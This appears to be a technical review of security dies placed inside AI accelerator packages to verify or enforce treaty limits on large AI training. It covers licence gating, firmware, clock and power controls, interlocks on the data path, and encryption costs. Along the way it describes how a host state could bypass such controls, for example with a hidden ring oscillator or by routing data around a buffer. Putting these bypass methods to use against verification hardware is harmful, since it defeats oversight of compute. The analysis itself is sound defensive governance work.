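# Security chiplets inside AI accelerator packages for treaty verification

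## Security dies, multi-die packages and the demands of treaty verification

A security die is a small piece of silicon inside the package of an AI accelerator, next to the main processor, that reports on or restricts what the processor does. Most of the interest in the idea comes from the fact that an organisation other than the accelerator's maker can design, manufacture and audit the die. If two rival states agree to limit the training of very large AI models, the state that wants evidence of compliance (the verifying state) will not readily accept it from a chip that the state holding the accelerators (the host state) may have designed. No agreement in force required such a die as of April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that international proposals for governing computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation.

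### Inside the package

An AI accelerator package contains several chips, or dies, under one lid. One or more compute dies in the middle do the arithmetic; Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Beside them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of memory dies on top of a logic die called the base die. HBM holds the model's weights and, during training, the gradients used to adjust them.

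The dies sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wires between them. Tiny solder joints called microbumps connect each die to the interposer. Vertical channels through the interposer and larger bumps beneath it connect to the substrate, a laminated base that spreads the contacts far enough apart to attach to a circuit board.

A chiplet is a die designed to be combined with others in one package. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes 2.5D integration, which places dies side by side on an interposer, from 3D integration, which stacks them. An accelerator typically uses both, since each HBM stack is itself a 3D assembly. A passive interposer contains only wiring, while an active one also contains transistors, so it could perform security functions itself.

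Links get much slower the further they lead from the compute die. *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying claims about AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives round figures for the H100: about 3 terabytes a second between the compute die and HBM, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, which joins neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the wider network. Newer accelerators have faster links, but the order is the same. On these figures, about 23 times as much data can move between processor and memory as can leave over PCIe, and a device outside the package cannot directly observe the faster traffic. Any extra die must also withstand the heat inside the package, which reaches 1,200 watts in Nvidia's B200, and work with the cooling plate that removes it.

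Today's packages do not mix parts from organisations that distrust each other. A later paper also called *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) observes that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in an existing 2.5D system and a second manufactures them. A security die that a foreign state has to trust would break with that practice.

In hardware security, a root of trust is the component on whose correct behaviour all other security claims depend. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware or activity. The H100 already has both. Ansari describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports that are checked by a protected environment on the server's CPU. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from accidental manufacturing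 differences between supposedly identical devices, so the secret need not be stored in memory, where an attacker with scanning equipment could read it. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuitry. A root of trust containing a Trojan could sign a false attestation with a genuine key, and the signature would still pass verification.

### Three places to put the checking hardware

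Verification hardware can sit in a module outside the package, on the board or elsewhere in the server. It can also be an on-die block, which is part of the compute die, or a security die, which is a separate piece of silicon in the same package.

The separate module is the easiest to trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the states agree on an open design that is as simple as possible, then scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Some versions could be added to accelerators already in service. But because the module is separate from the accelerator, it has to infer the accelerator's activity from network traffic, power draw or whatever data the accelerator passes along, and the host can tamper with what reaches it. Petrie and Aarne worry about tampering even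 when a module has permission to read HBM directly, because the reads pass through several other components and a sophisticated attacker might falsify them.

An on-die block has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can measure signals that never leave the silicon, and an attacker who wants to alter them probably needs something like a focused ion beam machine. The same mask prints the block and the processor around it, so no one can divert a batch of accelerators before the block is added. But a state auditing the block has to worry about everything else on the die, which is enormous and which its maker treats as a trade secret. Such chips also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A flaw in the silicon is usually permanent, and replacing 4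 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The usual argument for the on-die block also assumes that the attacker did not design the die. If the host state's own industry made the die, its designers can build in a way to bypass the block, and the difficulty of cutting into the silicon afterwards gives no protection against that.

The security die is appealing because it is small enough to audit by itself and its connections to the compute die run under and between components, where they are hard to probe. Whether it really has both advantages is much less clear. Williams and colleagues raise two objections to root-of-trust chiplets in general. An untrusted factory may compromise the chiplet, and the chiplet can monitor only the traffic that the network between the dies delivers to it, so a malicious neighbour can act undetected. Separate manufacture and audit, if they work,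 address the first problem but not the second. Williams and colleagues would rather put the security logic into an active interposer, through which all traffic between chiplets has to pass. Nabeel and colleagues had earlier rejected dedicated security chiplets on a passive interposer, partly because the chiplets would become a bottleneck for that traffic.

### Who is cheating whom

Those two papers assume, as a treaty inspector would, that every bought-in chiplet may contain a Trojan. But Nabeel and colleagues also assume that trusted parties make the interposer, assemble the package and control the place where it runs, and they exclude physical attacks by the end user. A treaty inspector cannot make these assumptions without further work, because the host state keeps the accelerators in its own buildings for years, with its own laboratories nearby.

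*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the likely cheats. Petrie and Aarne imagine a covert effort by hundreds of specialists in what may be a core skill of the state's security services. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists the main routes to cheating: compromise the factory that makes the verification hardware, divert devices to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or tamper with them quietly inside a declared one.

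The number of devices a host must defeat depends on its aim. Stealing confidential data may take only one compromised accelerator. A secret training run large enough to worry a treaty partner takes thousands or more, and each additional device gives inspectors another chance to notice the tampering. An expensive attack that an engineer must repeat by hand on each package is therefore far less useful to a treaty violator than a firmware flaw that works on every device.

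The verifying state has to guard against sabotage of the verification hardware's design as well as cheating once the hardware is in use. A host that helps design the hardware could plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular laser attack. The host, in turn, may worry that the security die is meant to spy on its models or to sabotage its computations with small errors, in the manner of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is both verifier and host and has both sets of concerns.

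Aarne and Petrie say that publishing a design may not be enough to show that it is secure, citing long-running speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They consider three remedies: a detailed international review of an existing design, a new design drawn up jointly by the states, or redundant processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match before the device will act. The third remedy would require two security dies in a package. This would block a backdoor in either die, but it would also give each bloc a part that can halt the other's accelerators.

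### Checking the past and binding the future

A treaty might require evidence of what accelerators have done, or it might require hardware that blocks certain operations. The two call for considerably different engineering.

To provide evidence about past use, the hardware has to make tampering visible but need not survive it. A host that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement is a covert adversary, and a broken seal or a device that stops reporting exposes it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Verification can also rely partly on other kinds of access. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical mechanisms that do not yet exist.

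A limit on future use has to hold even after the host has openly abandoned the treaty. The host then has no reason to hide, and Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts looking for an attack that works across a whole fleet. Since evidence of tampering no longer deters the host, the device has to respond to an attack by permanently disabling the accelerator before the attacker bypasses the limit or extracts the keys.

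The power to shut down an accelerator for breaking a rule is itself dangerous, because it could be used for other reasons in a crisis. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, comparable to nuclear safeguards, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems sound for a first generation of security dies, because a die that only reports needs less physical protection and poses less of a threat to the host.

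### The flexHEG proposal

Much of this thinking comes from the flexHEG proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and has access to the data and instructions going in and out. Its design is open, so anyone can audit it. The enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes their secrets if someone breaks in.

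The guarantee processor encrypts and signs the data that leaves the enclosure, so processors on many accelerators can combine their records to support a claim such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without disclosing the exact number or the model. Its firmware can also enforce rules. Depending on the configuration, either the owner alone or a quorum of states could change those rules, and devices might have to install an update about every three months to keep running. The tamper response stays separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

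Petrie and Aarne list a standalone chiplet as one place to put the guarantee processor in future accelerators, and as one way to build an interlock, a component through which all data must pass to enter or leave the accelerator. They say it would be useful for the processor to re-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, which takes about half a per cent of the chip's capacity. They do not work out a design for the chiplet, and their development plan concentrates on the network card, which third parties could replace without redesigning the accelerator.

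Not everyone involved thinks a separate die is necessary. In his talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad), who originated the concept, says that the early design used a separate processor because the team planned to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia chip, and that a future accelerator could include an isolated secure processor on the main die. This is reasonable if all parties trust the die's maker. If states distrust each other's manufacturers, however, they would again face the problem of auditing the whole compute die.

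### Tests for a security die

Petrie and Aarne break their proposal down into 25 design goals. Most of those that bear on a security die fall under five tests.

| Test | What a design has to show |
|---|---|
| Auditability | Both states can confirm that the die contains the agreed circuit, with no backdoor or deliberate flaw |
| Bypass resistance | The host cannot use the accelerator with the die removed, disabled or fed false data without detection or, for enforcement, cannot do so at all |
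| View of the workload | The die observes enough of the computation, with reliable timing, to support the claim it signs |
| Confidentiality | The die proves compliance without exposing weights, code or data to the verifying state or to a thief |
| Time to deploy | Enough accelerators carry the die, soon enough, for an agreement to rest on it |

These tests conflict. A die with a wider view of the workload needs faster connections and more logic, which takes longer to audit, and it has more secrets to leak. Any new silicon also starts at a disadvantage on time. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, but by their own rough estimate, hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older machines.

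The remaining goals, which include cost, power, cooling and network delay, limit any design. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent only with high-level backing.

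## Gating the compute die through boot, keys, clocks and power

A security die can stop a computation without observing it by withholding something the compute die needs, such as firmware, a key, a clock signal or power, until an agreed authority gives permission. This suits a small die because it takes little logic and no fast connection to the workload. However, several of these gates depend on circuits inside the compute die, which the verifying state has not audited.

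Some gates work only if the compute die's circuits respond as specified to a signal from the security die. Others withhold something the compute die physically cannot run without. The same gate can be of either kind, depending on who made the compute die. A reset signal will stop a processor from a neutral maker, but the host state's own industry could build a processor that keeps running despite the signal.

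| Gate | What carries it | What enforces it | If the compute die ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware check | An approval signal | The circuits that control start-up | It starts with unapproved firmware |
| Firmware decryption | A key in the security die | The compute die's lack of readable firmware | It starts from another copy |
| Memory and link keys | Session keys | The encryption engine | It stores or sends data unencrypted |
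| Reset | A wire through the interposer | The compute die's reset circuits | It keeps running |
| Clock | A wire through the interposer | The need for a timing signal | It runs on a hidden oscillator |
| Supply voltage | An enable wire to the voltage regulators | The regulators | It stops anyway, unless the host has altered the regulators |
| Licence | A signed message to the security die | Whichever gate above closes on expiry | It runs on if that gate is only a request |

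### Releasing the firmware

Nvidia already uses a separate component to guard firmware, the low-level code that a processor loads at start-up. In one version of the H100, a device called the CEC checks the contents of the firmware memory before the processor may start, according to the product brief quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The CEC also rejects outdated firmware, which might contain known flaws. A security die could do the same job from inside the package.

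A firmware signature check restricts the compute die only if the die has no other way to start. Even then, Petrie and Aarne explain, an attacker can swap the firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check so that it wrongly passes. Repeating the check several times makes this attack harder.

Encrypting the firmware and giving only the security die the key looks stronger, because a compute die without the key has no firmware to run. Petrie and Aarne consider a version in which breaking into the enclosure destroys a PUF-derived key, and with it access to the firmware or to coefficients tuned for the accelerator. They raise the serious objection that an attacker needs to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

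If each security die had a different key and the firmware were encrypted separately for each accelerator, extracting one key would reveal nothing about the others, and an encrypted copy from one accelerator would be useless on another. The decrypted firmware would still be the same on every accelerator, so anyone who had it could load it into any compute die that accepts firmware from a source other than its own security die. To prevent this, the compute die would have to check where its firmware came from, using circuits that the verifying state has not audited.

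If the protected content differed between devices, as tuned coefficients might, a leak from one accelerator would not unlock the rest. But an attacker with the tuning procedure could work out new coefficients for each device, and a dishonest compute die could save its coefficients the first time it received them. If the host state's own industry designed the compute die, nobody needs to leak anything, because its engineers wrote the firmware and the tuning procedure. The firmware gate is therefore useful mainly against thieves and smugglers.

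Hardware can hold the secret instead. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CITADEL, a security subsystem for single chips. It can supply an unlocking key to circuits that work properly only after they receive a particular input sequence. This protects a design from the factory that makes it, which does not know the sequence. Because the designer knows it, the method has the same limit as encrypted firmware.

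### Keys for memory and network links

No single accelerator can train a very large model in a reasonable time, so controlling the links between accelerators may be as useful as controlling start-up. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor on each accelerator generates a random session key for outgoing data and sends the encrypted key only to approved recipients. An outside authority can approve the list of recipients and limit bandwidth or time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest limiting the supply of decryption keys to cap how many accelerators can work together. Session keys also avoid the problem of leaked firmware, because an old key cannot decrypt data from a new session.

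Gating through keys depends on where the encryption engine sits. The H100's engine for PCIe traffic is on the processor itself. If the engine is on an unaudited compute die, two such dies could exchange data unencrypted, or pass their keys to accelerators outside the approved group. Moving the engine to the security die helps only if all the traffic passes through it. The security die would then control the data flow itself and would need to be much faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power, and encrypting all HBM traffic about 11 per cent.

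Destroying the memory encryption keys makes stored weights unreadable, which protects them against theft, but it doesn't stop a new job from starting with new data and a new key.

Link keys are also easier to defeat at scale than a start-up gate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. With a start-up gate, the host has to defeat the gate on every accelerator it wants to use.

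### Reset, clock and supply voltage

A reset signal holds a circuit in its starting state. In CITADEL, a switch at each block of the chip can keep that block in reset after the main processor has released it. In a multi-die package, the equivalent wire would run through the interposer to the compute die. It would cost almost nothing and carry no data, but it would work only if the compute die's reset circuits responded to it. The throttle and shutdown signals in the UCIe standard also depend on the compute die responding.

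The clock is harder to do without. A processor needs a regular timing signal, which it usually derives from an external reference, and an ordinary die stops when the reference does. A die designed to evade the control could contain its own source, such as a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth continuously. This takes fewer than 100 gates, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). Its signal would be less steady, and the fast links to memory might not work with it. But the oscillator would be very hard to find among 80 billion transistors.

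Cutting power would stop the compute die without relying on that die to be honest, but a small security die could not switch the current itself. For example, a B200 drawing 1,200 watts at an assumed 0.8 volts takes 1,500 amperes. The security die would instead send an enable signal to the voltage regulators. If these are on the circuit board, outside the package, the host could easily reach them and either replace them or wire the enable input permanently on. Regulators inside the package would be better protected but would add to the audit and the heat. Raj and colleagues kept the rest of the chip's power management out of CITADEL's control because of the complexity it would add.

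Petrie and Aarne also describe a cruder use of voltage. Capacitors charge during normal operation and, in response to tampering, discharge into critical parts of the processor, destroying them. The compute die needs no redesign and cannot block the discharge, but the method is unsuitable for dealing with a late licence because it destroys the processor.

Petrie's off-switch design instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the compute die, each doing a simple job the processor needs, such as routing packets of data left or right. A block without current authorisation stops doing its job. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them. But an auditor has to confirm that every path through the die is gated, which brings back the need to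 audit the whole compute die.

Petrie also suggests placing blocks in the logic layers of an HBM stack. This seems more promising for a separately made die, because a processor cut off from its memory is of little use for large models, even if its designers have hidden something in it.

### One licence cycle

A licence determines when a gate opens and for how long. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and an action that limits the chip when the licence runs out. Intel already sells a version called On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock chip functions.

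Petrie's 2024 design works through firmware and counts clock cycles. Its example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about 7.7 days at an assumed 1.5 gigahertz. The later off-switch design starts from zero each time the power comes on. If that later design were moved to a security die, its cycle would run as follows.

1. The power comes on with the usage allowance at zero and the gate closed. The security die generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once.
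2. The host sends the nonce to the authoriser, over a network or on a storage device.
3. The authoriser, which may be several states signing together, decides whether to allow further use and signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The security die checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. It rejects an old licence because the nonce does not match. The public key is not secret, so scanning the die reveals nothing that would help to forge a licence.
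5. The security die raises the allowance and opens the gate, for instance by releasing reset.
6. The allowance falls as the accelerator runs, and the host requests a new licence before it reaches zero.
7. If no licence arrives in time, the gate closes.

The meter in step 6 is a weak point for a security die that cannot observe the workload. The security die can measure elapsed time with its own clock, and it can count cycles if it supplies the compute die's clock. To count arithmetic operations, it would have to rely on the compute die's counters. Petrie and Aarne point out that a host could also leave a chip idle to save cycles for later. Elapsed time avoids both problems and is probably the best unit for a first design.

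If the connection fails, the accelerator keeps running until its allowance is gone, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a backup. But a power cut during the outage resets the allowance to zero, and the accelerator then stays off until a new nonce has gone out and a licence has come back.

The 2024 design could store several numbered licences in advance, but a host could stockpile them for use after leaving the treaty. Longer licences have the same drawback, because a three-month licence will cover a three-month outage but will also give a host that leaves the treaty up to three months of further use.

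The nonce from a single security die is only 16 bytes, but it has to leave the data centre, which may worry a host that keeps its accelerators off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. These would work with numbered licences but not with nonces.

Licences also help when accelerators go missing. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that moves chips to a secret site and claims to have lost them. If the authoriser verifiably stops licensing those chips, the other side has less reason to worry about where they are.

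### When the security die itself fails

If the security die breaks, it cannot check licences, and the authoriser cannot repair it remotely. The accelerator then stays off if the design is fail-closed, or can run unsupervised if it is fail-open.

If the security dies in 100,000 accelerators failed at a rate of 1 per cent a year, there would be 1,000 failures a year, or about 2.7 a day. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. The assumed failure rate would have added about 24 more, a 5 per cent increase that operators could probably cope with.

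The lost hardware may bother them more. If nobody can replace the die inside a finished package, a fail-closed design scraps 1,000 accelerators a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. These figures also hold only if the dies fail independently. A shared design flaw could stop the whole fleet on the same day. Losing every copy of the authoriser's signing keys could do the same, so Petrie recommends keeping backups of them in several places.

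Fail-open avoids these losses but gives the host a reason to break the dies. In the same example, if the verifying state knows only that the natural failure rate is between 1 and 2 per cent, the host could break another 1,000 dies a year without standing out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators send a regular "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stop sending it. With prompt inspection and removal of failed packages, fail-open seems workable for a treaty that relies on reports, but it is not workable for a limit meant to hold after the host has expelled the inspectors.

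Several proposals would slow an accelerator instead of stopping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes severe slowdown as an alternative to shutdown when a licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes continuous throttling within the processor, targeted at particular workloads. Petrie and Aarne consider a reduced level of service that no later update could remove, but nobody could then patch a security flaw in that fallback without the user's cooperation.

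Throttling inside the processor depends on the compute die, but a security die could impose a simpler limit by itself, such as releasing reset for ten minutes in every hour. That would reduce the disruption from a late licence. A failed security die could not impose this limit, so the designer still has to choose between fail-open and fail-closed.

### The host state's fear of sabotage

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage over their computing. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case, in which one state finds a way around the gate on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's chips.

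They suggest letting a majority of the approving states, or even one of them, extend the current firmware's life when the full group cannot agree. An operating licence could likewise need a signature from only one of several major states, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. This does not work with only two states, because either the host can license its own chips, which makes the gate ineffective against it, or the verifying state's signature is necessary and that state can shut down the host's accelerators. Third parties could help, but both states would have to trust them. An approver could also secretly sign an extension of older, looser rules for its own data centres.

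Signing rules don't protect against a trigger hidden in the security die. Petrie and Aarne mention sabotage set off by a signal or a timer, and a timer would work even in a data centre with no outside connection. The possible damage depends on what the die controls. A die that controls only reset can stop work, which the host would notice at once. A die with fine control over clock or voltage might also cause small Stuxnet-style errors, which would be much harder to trace. A host would be right to insist on a coarse on/off gate and to audit the die itself.

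Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements enforced by hardware limits. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can abandon it immediately. Under a hardware limit, the other side would first have to unlock its own accelerators, while the cheating side built up a lead. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where even a brief violation could be catastrophic or decisive, but they do not currently find such cases very plausible. Their argument adds to the case for a first security die that only reports. If the die does have a gate, its licences should last a long time and it should be unable to disable the accelerator permanently.

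## Placing the security die on the data path

A reset wire or a firmware check works only if the compute die responds as designed. The security die is harder for the host to defeat if it sits on the path that data takes to and from the compute die, because disabling it also cuts off the data. Petrie and Aarne's interlock sits on this path, so it can measure the traffic directly instead of relying on the compute die's reports. But it has to keep up with the accelerator, since any traffic it holds up slows the whole machine.

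The security die could sit on the links that leave the package or beneath the memory stacks. Alternatively, an active interposer could perform the security die's functions.

| Position | What it can observe | What it can block | Load on an H100 | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External links | Data and instructions entering and leaving the package | Communication with other accelerators, and new work | About 1 terabyte a second | Computation that stays inside the package |
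| HBM stacks | Weights, gradients and programs in memory | Use of the memory | About 3 terabytes a second, divided among the stacks | Data that stays on the compute die or goes straight to a link |
| Active interposer | Traffic between dies, and external traffic routed through its circuits | Any of those transfers | Up to about 4 terabytes a second | Computation inside a single die |

The external links look like the best place for a first security die because they carry the least data and a very large training run needs them. A die in one of the other positions could observe the computation more directly, but it would need much faster circuits. The published designs for those positions are either brief proposals or simulations of far slower processors.

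### An interlock on the external links

On an H100, this interlock would carry the NVLink and PCIe traffic. The package designer would wire the compute die's links only to the security die, and only the security die's links would leave the package. Data from another accelerator would therefore pass through the security die before reaching the compute die.

1. The security die receives the encrypted data and holds it in a buffer.
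2. It looks up the sender's session key, decrypts the data and checks that nobody has altered it.
3. It records whatever the current rules require, such as the sender, the amount of data and the time.
4. It passes the data to the compute die, or discards it if the sender is not on the approved list.

Outgoing data takes the same route in the other direction, with encryption as the last step.

The security die can function without information about how the compute die works. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect the interlock to be easier to adapt to new accelerators, with less information from their designers. That would help if the host's own industry made the compute die and wanted to keep its design secret. The traffic also helps distinguish a huge training run from harmless work, because an accelerator does much the same matrix multiplication in both, and the difference shows mainly in how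 data moves between accelerators.

But the interlock cannot observe what happens to the data between arrival and departure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could also read HBM directly. In today's accelerators, however, the compute die's memory controller would handle those reads, so a malicious compute die could return false data.

The interlock must also be the only way for data to leave the package. A package has many other connections for power, management and testing, and a compute die with one undeclared fast connection could send its gradients around the security die. Inspectors would therefore have to check the package wiring as well as the die. Slow hidden channels would be harder to find, though they carry much less data.

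Speed is the main engineering problem. NVLink and PCIe together carry 1,028 gigabytes a second on an H100, and every byte has to enter the security die on one side and leave on the other, so the die's connections must handle more than 2 terabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne note that an interlock may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster, whereas a passive measuring device could stay the same for longer. Each upgrade would require another audit.

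Their preferred solution would give the guarantee processor direct access to a simple part of the path, such as a buffer, and control of the encryption hardware, but not responsibility for the rest of the link. An even easier version would only read the buffer and leave encryption to other components. Both versions would leave less for auditors to examine. However, if the host's industry built the rest of the link, it could route some data around the buffer. Between states that distrust each other's manufacturers, the easier version could therefore serve as a monitor but not as an interlock.

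Encrypted links also cause a problem for switches that perform calculations on data as it passes through, as in Nvidia's SHARP system. The switches can't do this with encrypted data, so Petrie and Aarne would make each one a trusted node that decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result. The states would then have to audit these switches too, unless the host gave up the feature.

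Another weakness comes from sending the same data to many recipients. To avoid encrypting it separately for each one, every sender uses a single session key and shares it with all its recipients. Anyone who breaks into one recipient can then forge messages from every sender whose key that recipient holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a running hash, a short fingerprint of everything they have sent, with a private key they never share. This would expose a forgery later, but it wouldn't stop the accelerator from using the forged data first.

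### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and produces a tag showing whether anyone has changed it. With a 256-bit key, the AES part applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The tag takes about half as long again, bringing the total to about 75. The fraction of the accelerator's capacity needed is then:

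bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ peak operations per second

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. Encrypting 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic takes 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, or about 3 per cent of that capacity. The table shows the same calculation for Corsair, an inference accelerator that d-Matrix (2025) rates at 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second.

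| Accelerator | Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of peak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| H100 | NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| H100 | HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| Corsair | PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.4% |
| Corsair | DMX Bridge, a link to other accelerators | 512 GB/s | 1.6% |
| Corsair | LPDDR5 memory | 400 GB/s | 1.3% |

Petrie and Aarne mistakenly give the HBM bandwidth in their PCIe line, but their result of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

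Encryption would burden Corsair less than the H100, mainly because Corsair's external memory is much slower. In accelerators that use HBM, however, memory is getting faster. Nvidia's Blackwell generation reaches 8 terabytes a second, and encrypting all of that would take 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 30 per cent of an H100's capacity.

A security die would use dedicated circuits instead of the accelerator's arithmetic units, so these percentages can't be used to estimate its size. An AES circuit that processes one 16-byte block per cycle at 1 gigahertz would handle 16 gigabytes a second. The die would need 8 of these circuits for an H100's PCIe traffic, 57 for NVLink and 188 for HBM. Network cards that encrypt data in transit already run at up to 100 gigabytes a second, according to Petrie and Aarne. Protecting NVLink would take nine times that speed, which is demanding but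 doesn't require a new kind of circuit.

The delay can be small because AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and a nonce, and the hardware can prepare this stream before the data arrives. The authentication tag can follow separately. If the sender ever uses the same nonce twice with the same key, an attacker may be able to work out secret key material. A security die that loses the counter it uses to generate nonces in a power cut should therefore switch to a new key.

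For HBM, 11 per cent is probably too low. An attacker who can't read encrypted memory might still replace a value with an older one that was valid when the accelerator wrote it. *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) explains that trusted hardware prevents this by keeping a version number for every block of memory and protecting the numbers with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. Checking the tree requires so many extra memory reads that existing schemes protect only a few megabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM.

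The tags also need space and bandwidth. HBM moves data in fixed units of 32 bytes, according to an abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliability Extension Architecture For Cost-Effective HBM*. A full 16-byte tag for each unit would add 50 per cent to the traffic. A tag covering a larger block would add less, but the hardware would have to read the whole block to check any part of it.

A first design could reasonably leave HBM unencrypted and rely on the package and its enclosure to keep attackers away from the HBM wires. Encrypting only NVLink and PCIe would take the equivalent of 3.9 per cent of an H100.

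Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding scheme for cases where even that is too much. It authenticates only a random sample of the traffic. The two security dies share a secret seed that determines which blocks carry a real tag and which carry a fake one. The receiver then checks a random subset of the real tags. The cryptographic circuits have to run constantly, because an attacker who could detect when they were active would learn which blocks were safe to change.

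Suppose the receiver checks one block in 100. A host that alters 500 blocks has a 0.99<sup>500</sup> chance of escaping notice, or about 0.7 per cent, but a host that alters only one has a 99 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the most important messages, such as a running count of operations. Anyone who taps the link can also read the data, so the scheme might suit a treaty in which each host trusts its own network, but it would not protect a model's weights from theft.

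### Beneath the memory stacks

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks, where it would observe memory traffic directly. The chiplet could sign claims about snapshots of memory or the instructions given to the accelerator, or check random samples of the computations and data transfers the host reports. Because leading accelerators all use the HBM standard, one design might fit several of them. An attacker would also have trouble reaching a chiplet under a memory stack. Petrie aims for a guarantee that doesn't rely on any other component, including the compute die.

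A security die in this position is also a strong gate, because HBM has no easy substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that ordinary DDR memory is cheap and dense but too slow, while SRAM, the memory built into processors, is extremely fast but stores little for its size.

The chiplet could not keep a full log, because H100 memory traffic comes to 3 terabytes a second. It would have to record summaries or samples, and sampling one byte in 10,000 would still produce 300 megabytes a second. Accelerators also tend to spread neighbouring pieces of data across all their memory stacks to use the full bandwidth. A chiplet under one stack would then hold only fragments of each weight matrix, and the chiplets would need a protected way to combine their records.

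Timing also limits where the chiplet can go, because a conventional HBM controller relies on replies arriving after a fixed number of clock cycles. A chiplet that only monitored the wires would add little delay, but it could not block requests. One that received each request before passing it on could block requests, but the extra delay might require changes to the controller on the compute die. A design that needed the manufacturer's cooperation for each new accelerator model would lose some of the portability that Petrie hopes for.

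Even a complete record might be of little use if the compute die scrambled its data before writing it to memory. The sampled checks in Petrie's proposal matter here because the host would have to describe the data well enough for the chiplet to repeat part of the computation.

#### Commercial logic under the stack

Memory makers now offer custom base dies with circuits chosen by the customer. Nvidia's NVHBM, from August 2026, moves the memory controller under the stack. These products put logic where Petrie wants to put the guarantee chiplet, which suggests the position is practical.

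They may also make his proposal harder to carry out. If the controller is under the stack, it becomes another piece of unaudited silicon, and the interface to it may be specific to one company, so a guarantee chiplet for standard HBM might not fit. The states would have to persuade each accelerator maker to include their die in its custom design, or settle on a common interface. This placement does have an advantage, because the compute die can send simple requests to read or write an address, which a security die could interpret more easily than the low-level commands that operate memory cells.

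Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)*, propose connecting memory inside the package through UCIe, an open standard for links between dies. A security die between the compute die and the memory could then use the same published interface on both sides. Their reasons for the proposal are commercial. HBM provides about 20 times the bandwidth of LPDDR for the same capacity but costs five to ten times as much.

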